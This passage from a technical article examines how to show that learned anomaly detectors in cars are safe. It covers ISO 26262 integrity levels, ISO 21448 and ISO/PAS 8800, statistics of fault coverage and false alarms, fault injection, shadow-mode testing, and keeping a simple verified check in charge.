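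If a detector raised one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving, a million cars each driven for an hour a day would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. If each one led to a maintenance inspection, at an assumed €100, the inspections would cost €100,000 a day. If each one braked the car instead, there would be 1,000 needless braking events a day, with a risk of a rear-end collision whenever another vehicle was close behind.

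Under ISO 26262, such an unneeded intervention is itself a hazard, which engineers rate for severity, exposure and controllability. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening, survival uncertain), exposure from E1 to E4, and controllability from C0 to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorous the development has to be. When all three ratings are 1 or more, adding their digits gives the same result as the table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals give QM (quality management), which means that ISO 26262 adds no safety requirements.

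Full braking triggered by a false alarm on a motorway could rate S3, E4 and C3, which makes it ASIL D. A gentle torque reduction might rate S1, E4 and C2, which makes it ASIL A. A weaker reaction can therefore lower the ASIL, but making false alarms rarer does not, because exposure (E) describes how often the car is in a situation where the intervention would be dangerous, such as dense motorway traffic.

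### What the standards and the law require

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. If a detector is to protect against such a malfunction, engineers have to develop it to the ASIL of the requirement it fulfils. They also have to show what share of failures it covers, that detection and reaction fit within the fault-tolerant time interval, and that the detector does not fail together with the part it monitors. Finding a leaking turbocharger hose would not count towards this coverage, because the fault is mechanical.

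Developing a neural network to an ASIL is difficult because many of the usual methods assume a specification and readable code. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) calculated what share of the methods recommended by ISO 26262 remain usable, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If software has a specification but nobody can interpret its implementation, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods, such as inspection. If the implementation is interpretable but there is no specification, about half of each remain. A neural anomaly detector has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is no substitute for a specification, because it is always incomplete and may not represent the inputs the car will meet.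 Simpler detectors, such as histograms, have the advantage that an engineer can inspect them.

If a detector misclassifies ice as a steering fault and its alarm triggers braking, ISO 21448 applies because the detector is working as built. Abbaspour and colleagues show that a QM rating does not rule out this kind of hazard. In their example, a hands-off driving feature misidentifies the road as a motorway and offers to steer. The hazard is rated S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These add up to 6, which gives a QM rating, so ISO 26262 sets no ASIL. The car could still leave its lane and hit another vehicle, so ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk.

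It is less clear whether a telemetry detector needs this second analysis. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, consider ISO 21448 unnecessary for a learned battery estimator because it uses no complex sensors such as cameras or radar. That may be reasonable for an estimator with three inputs, but a detector that has to distinguish faults from ice, trailers and worn tyres faces the same ambiguity as a camera system. If an alarm could slow the car, leaving out the analysis would be hard to justify.

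ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), supplements both standards with guidance on learned models. It covers the choice and checking of datasets, tests of the model, safety analysis, data collection in the field, and approval of a retrained model before it returns to service. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) applies the ISO document's dataset rules to every stage from collection and labelling to maintenance. For a telemetry detector, a dataset requirement might specify a minimum number of hours with a trailer or in frost. If the detector runs on the carmaker's servers, the ISO document covers its effect on the car's safety but not its development.

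Teams also have to turn a general safety goal into testable error rates. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already done this. These rates are easy to set badly. In an example requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues, at least 99% of classifications must be correct and no more than one may be false in ten hours. Their module calculates its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each calculation counts as a classification, the first limit would permit 1,800 errors in that time, but the second would permit only one.

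ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are all under revision. As of December 2026, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, but drafts of the next edition's parts on supporting processes and hardware entered a 12-week ballot on October 14, 2026. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is also still current, and ISO had a working draft of its successor in July 2026. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026.

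These standards are not laws. In the European Union, a new car model needs type approval before it goes on sale. Under UN Regulation No. 79 on steering, the manufacturer must explain the safety concept of its electronic controls to the approval authority, which can simulate faults to check how the controls react. UN Regulation No. 156 requires a controlled process for software updates. The requirements for high-risk AI in the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, do not apply directly to vehicles under the type-approval regulations, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes further rules for AI safety components under those regulations. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk.

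### Independence from the monitored part

A safety mechanism is of little use if the fault it should detect also disables it. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, distinguish common-cause failures, in which one event disables both the mechanism and the component it monitors, from cascading failures, in which a fault in one causes the other to fail.

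When the supply voltage to the Camry's two pedal sensors sagged, both readings fell, so comparing them revealed little. A learned detector could be exposed to the same kind of common cause through a shared clock, a gateway or the ECU that it monitors. The detector could also start a cascading failure if its calculations took so much processor time that a control task ran late.

A detector that does well in tests can miss many more failures in service if even a small share of those failures also disable the detector. Suppose it misses 1% of failures in tests, but 5% of failures in service disable it. Out of 100 failures in service, it would miss those five and about one of the other 95, so its coverage would be about 94% instead of 99%.

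Learned detectors can also share gaps in their training data. Morikawa and Matsubara propose using at least three learned components with different inputs, or with different models, training data and development teams. If three detectors each missed 10% of faults independently, together they would miss only 0.1% of faults. But if their nominal training data all came from cars with the same unnoticed wiring leak, all three would learn to treat the leak as normal.

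### How many faults and how many hours?

Suppose a detector's true coverage is c. The chance that it detects n independent faults without a miss is cⁿ. A test with no misses supports a coverage above c at 95% confidence if

cⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln c

If a detector catches all 29 independent faults in a test, that is enough to show 90% coverage with 95% confidence, because a detector with exactly 90% coverage would catch them all with probability 0.9²⁹, or 0.047. Showing 99% coverage takes 299 faults. A single miss raises the number needed considerably.

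| Coverage to support | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 97% | 99 | 157 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

These levels matter because ISO 26262 sets targets for a related measure, the single-point fault metric, of at least 90% for ASIL B, 97% for ASIL C and 99% for ASIL D. The metric is the share of the hardware's failure rate that is either harmless or controlled by a safety mechanism. The team has to fix the number of test faults beforehand, because if it keeps adding faults until the result is good enough, the confidence is lower than 95%. A detection should also count only if it leaves enough time for the reaction.

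The AxonAD recording contains 30 faults. Even detecting all of them, with a threshold chosen beforehand, would only just support a claim of 90% coverage.

False alarms need a different calculation. If they occur independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of having none in N hours is e^(−λN). This falls to 5% when λN is about 3, so N hours of fault-free driving without an alarm support, at 95% confidence, a rate below

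λ ≈ 3 / N

To support the rate of one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a team needs 3,000 hours without a false alarm. Unneeded emergency braking requires a much stricter limit. ISO 26262 sets a target for random hardware failures at ASIL D of less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Showing that unneeded braking is as rare would take 300 million hours without a case. A thousand test cars that each drive an hour a day would need about 820 years to cover those hours, while a million customers' cars driving the same amount would need 300 days.

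### Why the real evidence is weaker

Both formulas assume independent cases that represent what the car will meet in service. Overlapping windows break the first assumption. A fault that lasts 108 steps can produce 108 flagged windows, and counting each as a case would appear to support 97% coverage, although the detector has found only one fault. At ten windows a second, an hour without an alarm contains 36,000 windows, which suggests a false-positive rate below 1 in 12,000. If each window is 100 steps long, only 360 of them do not overlap, and these only support a rate below 1 in 120. Hours are not fully independent either, since 3,000 hours from one warm month contain no frost.

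Injected faults make the second assumption doubtful. Klymenko's detection rate was 96.3% on simulated events, with a statistical uncertainty of about 0.7 percentage points either way, but it fell to 80.8% on recorded signals. The large sample made the first figure precise but could not correct for the difference between simulated and recorded signals.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's error as the total probability of the inputs on which it is wrong, which depends on the conditions of use. The same detector therefore has different error rates for different drivers. Suppose it raises one false alarm per 2,000 hours in ordinary driving and one per 100 hours with a trailer. If 2% of the fleet's driving hours involve a trailer, the fleet average is about one false alarm per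 1,450 hours, but a driver who always tows gets 20 times as many false alarms per hour as one who never does.

### Weighting coverage by failure rate

Diagnostic coverage is not the share of fault types that a detector finds. It weights each type by how often it occurs:

DC = Σ λᵢdᵢ / Σ λᵢ

where λᵢ is the failure rate of type i and dᵢ is the share of those failures that the detector finds. The table gives invented figures for a steering-angle sensor.

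| Failure | Failures per billion hours | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Broken wire | 80 | 100% |
| Frozen value | 15 | 90% |
| Slow drift | 5 | 20% |

The plain average of the detection shares is 70%, but the weighted coverage is 94.5% because the easiest failure to detect is also the most common. If the rates for broken wires and drift were swapped, the same detector's coverage would be 34.5%. A test with equal numbers of each fault can therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate coverage.

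The weighting also shows how much a detector adds to the existing checks. A voltage limit already detects the broken wire, which gives 80% coverage without machine learning. The learned detector adds 14.5 percentage points.

Many coordination faults cannot be included in this sum. Under ISO 26262, engineers calculate coverage for random hardware failures, whose rates they can estimate. Software errors and wrongly calibrated sensors have no such rates. The standard addresses these systematic faults through a rigorous development process. A detector may still find them, but a coverage percentage cannot measure how well it does so.

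### From a fault list to tests on hardware

A safety argument for a detector could start with a list of faults. Skoglund and colleagues take four typical sensor failures from ISO 26262: out-of-range signals, offsets, values stuck within the valid range, and oscillation. For each fault, the list should give its failure rate, the smallest size that is dangerous, the time available for a reaction, and any existing check that finds it. A list covering six fault patterns on each of nineteen channels would have 114 entries. To support 90% coverage for every entry separately, the detector would have to catch 3,306 injected faults without a miss, and 99% coverage would require 34,086.

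Hardware-in-the-loop tests are a good way to obtain such numbers because they put no vehicle or driver at risk. Abboush and colleagues alter only the signals on the CAN bus, so they do not have to change the software under test. For each test they set the type of fault, the signal, the start time and the duration, and they record the reaction every 10 milliseconds.

Tests also have to vary the car's operating state. Skoglund and colleagues' network estimates a battery's charge from its voltage, current and temperature. They forced individual bits of these inputs to stay at 0 or 1 during a discharge. One such fault in the voltage input had no effect until the charge fell below about 44%. At higher voltages the bit already had the forced value, so a test on a nearly full battery would have missed the fault.

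The effect of a fault also depends on the manoeuvre. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests in which a self-driving system on real embedded hardware lost some of its camera images. When it lost 1% of them, it completed at least 97% of both sharp turns and overtaking manoeuvres. At a loss of 10%, it completed 89% of sharp turns but only 55% of overtaking manoeuvres. Real hardware also shows timing variations that a pure simulation can miss.

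*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) identifies fault injection as one of the main costs of certification. It proposes a learning program that picks each new fault by how much coverage it is likely to add. This could find gaps quickly, but the chosen faults would no longer be a representative sample, so the table of 29 and 299 faults would not apply to them. A team could use the program to improve the detector and then test it on a separate random sample.

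A timing test on the final chip can only put a statistical limit on how often the detector misses its deadline, no matter how many windows finish in time. If the role has a strict deadline, the design should also fix the amount of calculation per window and reserve processor time for it.

### Silent running and staged release

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the detector scores real driving in customers' cars but takes no action. This provides the varied, fault-free hours that the 3/N calculation needs, but very little evidence on coverage, because faults are so rare. Suppose a dangerous sensor fault occurs 100 times per billion hours. Ten thousand cars that each drive an hour a day would produce one such fault about every 2.7 years, so collecting 29 would take about 79 years. Evidence on missed faults therefore has to come mainly from fault injection, while the fleet provides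 most of the evidence on false alarms.

An alarm without a trouble code might be false, or it might indicate a fault that the existing checks missed. To find out which, workshops would have to examine a sample of the flagged cars. They would also have to examine a sample of unflagged cars, because faults the detector missed would otherwise go unnoticed. Running the detector silently also cannot show how drivers react to a warning or how the car behaves after an intervention.

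A staged release can fill these gaps while limiting harm. The carmaker might first use the alarms as maintenance advice, then show warnings in a small number of cars, and only then allow a weak intervention. A thousand cars can collect 3,000 hours of driving in three days, but three days cover only one kind of weather, so each stage should have a minimum duration as well as a minimum number of driving hours. Each stage should also have a false-alarm rate at which the carmaker stops the release.

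### Monitoring the monitor

A detector that has stopped working raises no alarms, so from outside it looks the same as a working detector in a healthy car. The ECU can test for this by feeding the detector a stored window of faulty data at every start and checking that the score exceeds the threshold. Skoglund and colleagues include such test patterns among the measures for their battery network, along with continuous checks for stuck or oscillating outputs. A stored window can reveal a damaged model file, but not that the car has changed since training. To detect such changes, the carmaker has to compare alarm rates across software versions, seasons and vehicle ages.

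Updates can invalidate earlier evidence. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires any modified AI system to be approved again before it returns to service. Andreasyan and colleagues expect over-the-air updates to make this a recurring cost. If only the detector has changed, the carmaker can run the new version on stored drives instead of waiting for new ones. At the earlier estimate of 27 MB an hour, 3,000 hours take up only 81 GB. But if the update changes how the car itself behaves, the old drives no longer represent it, and the count of alarm-free hours has to start again.

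ISO 26262 also allows a proven-in-use argument, which relies on a component's service record. This argument is difficult to make for a learned detector that is retrained frequently, because the record belongs to a model that is no longer in use.

### Reported uses

The vehicle studies with the most detailed results did not test detectors in a safety role. STREAM-VAE, AxonAD, TeVAE and the nine EngineAD detectors scored recordings, and none acted on a car in traffic. Abboush and colleagues use learned fault diagnosis to help engineers analyse recordings from virtual test drives during development. Skoglund and colleagues ran a battery estimator on laboratory data and left tests of its safety monitor to future work.

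A safety argument would need a false-alarm rate from a fleet in service and a count of real faults that a detector found in time to prevent harm. These studies provide neither, though carmakers may have gone further without publishing the results.

### Should a simple check stay in charge?

Safety engineers often put a simple, thoroughly tested check in control of a complex component. In the battery design by Skoglund and colleagues, a monitor without machine learning reads the voltage and temperature. It can block the network's estimate to prevent thermal runaway, in which a battery heats itself uncontrollably. The engineers then have to develop only the monitor to a high integrity level. Morikawa and Matsubara describe the same arrangement and would treat the learned component as not safety-related, provided the monitor is sufficiently independent.

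Simple checks can also work well against faults that a network handles poorly. In the battery experiment, the network takes inputs scaled to between 0 and 1. The voltage fault that appeared below 44% charge multiplies a scaled reading between 0.25 and 0.5 by four, so 0.4 becomes 1.6. A range check would catch this immediately, without training data.

The objection to simple checks is that they miss coordination faults, which are the main reason for using a learned detector. Skoglund and colleagues acknowledge that if the monitor cannot intervene in every dangerous failure mode, the complex component keeps part of the responsibility for safety.

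How much a learned detector adds to a simple check depends on how the two are combined. Suppose the simple check finds 90% of failures, weighted by failure rate, and the learned detector finds half of the rest. If either can trigger the reaction, coverage rises to 95%, but the false alarms of both add up. If both must agree, coverage cannot exceed 90%, because the simple check never confirms a fault it cannot detect. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but removes the benefit for coordination faults.

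The simple check is better used to limit the reaction than to confirm the fault. For example, the learned detector might request a switch to a backup steering controller, and a verified rule would allow it only if the backup had passed its own test and the steering angle would not jump. The rule then only has to determine whether the switch is safe, whether or not the fault is real. This works only where a mild reaction exists, so it does not work for emergency braking on a motorway. Even a smooth switch to the backup leaves the car without a spare controller.

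Engineers can also turn patterns the detector finds into rules. If fleet alarms repeatedly show that shaft speed and wheel speed disagree, an engineer can write a check for that relation and test it thoroughly. The learned detector would then be useful mainly for faults that nobody has listed. Its coverage of those faults is impossible to calculate, so it can support maintenance advice or a cautious warning, but the safety argument cannot depend on it to find them.
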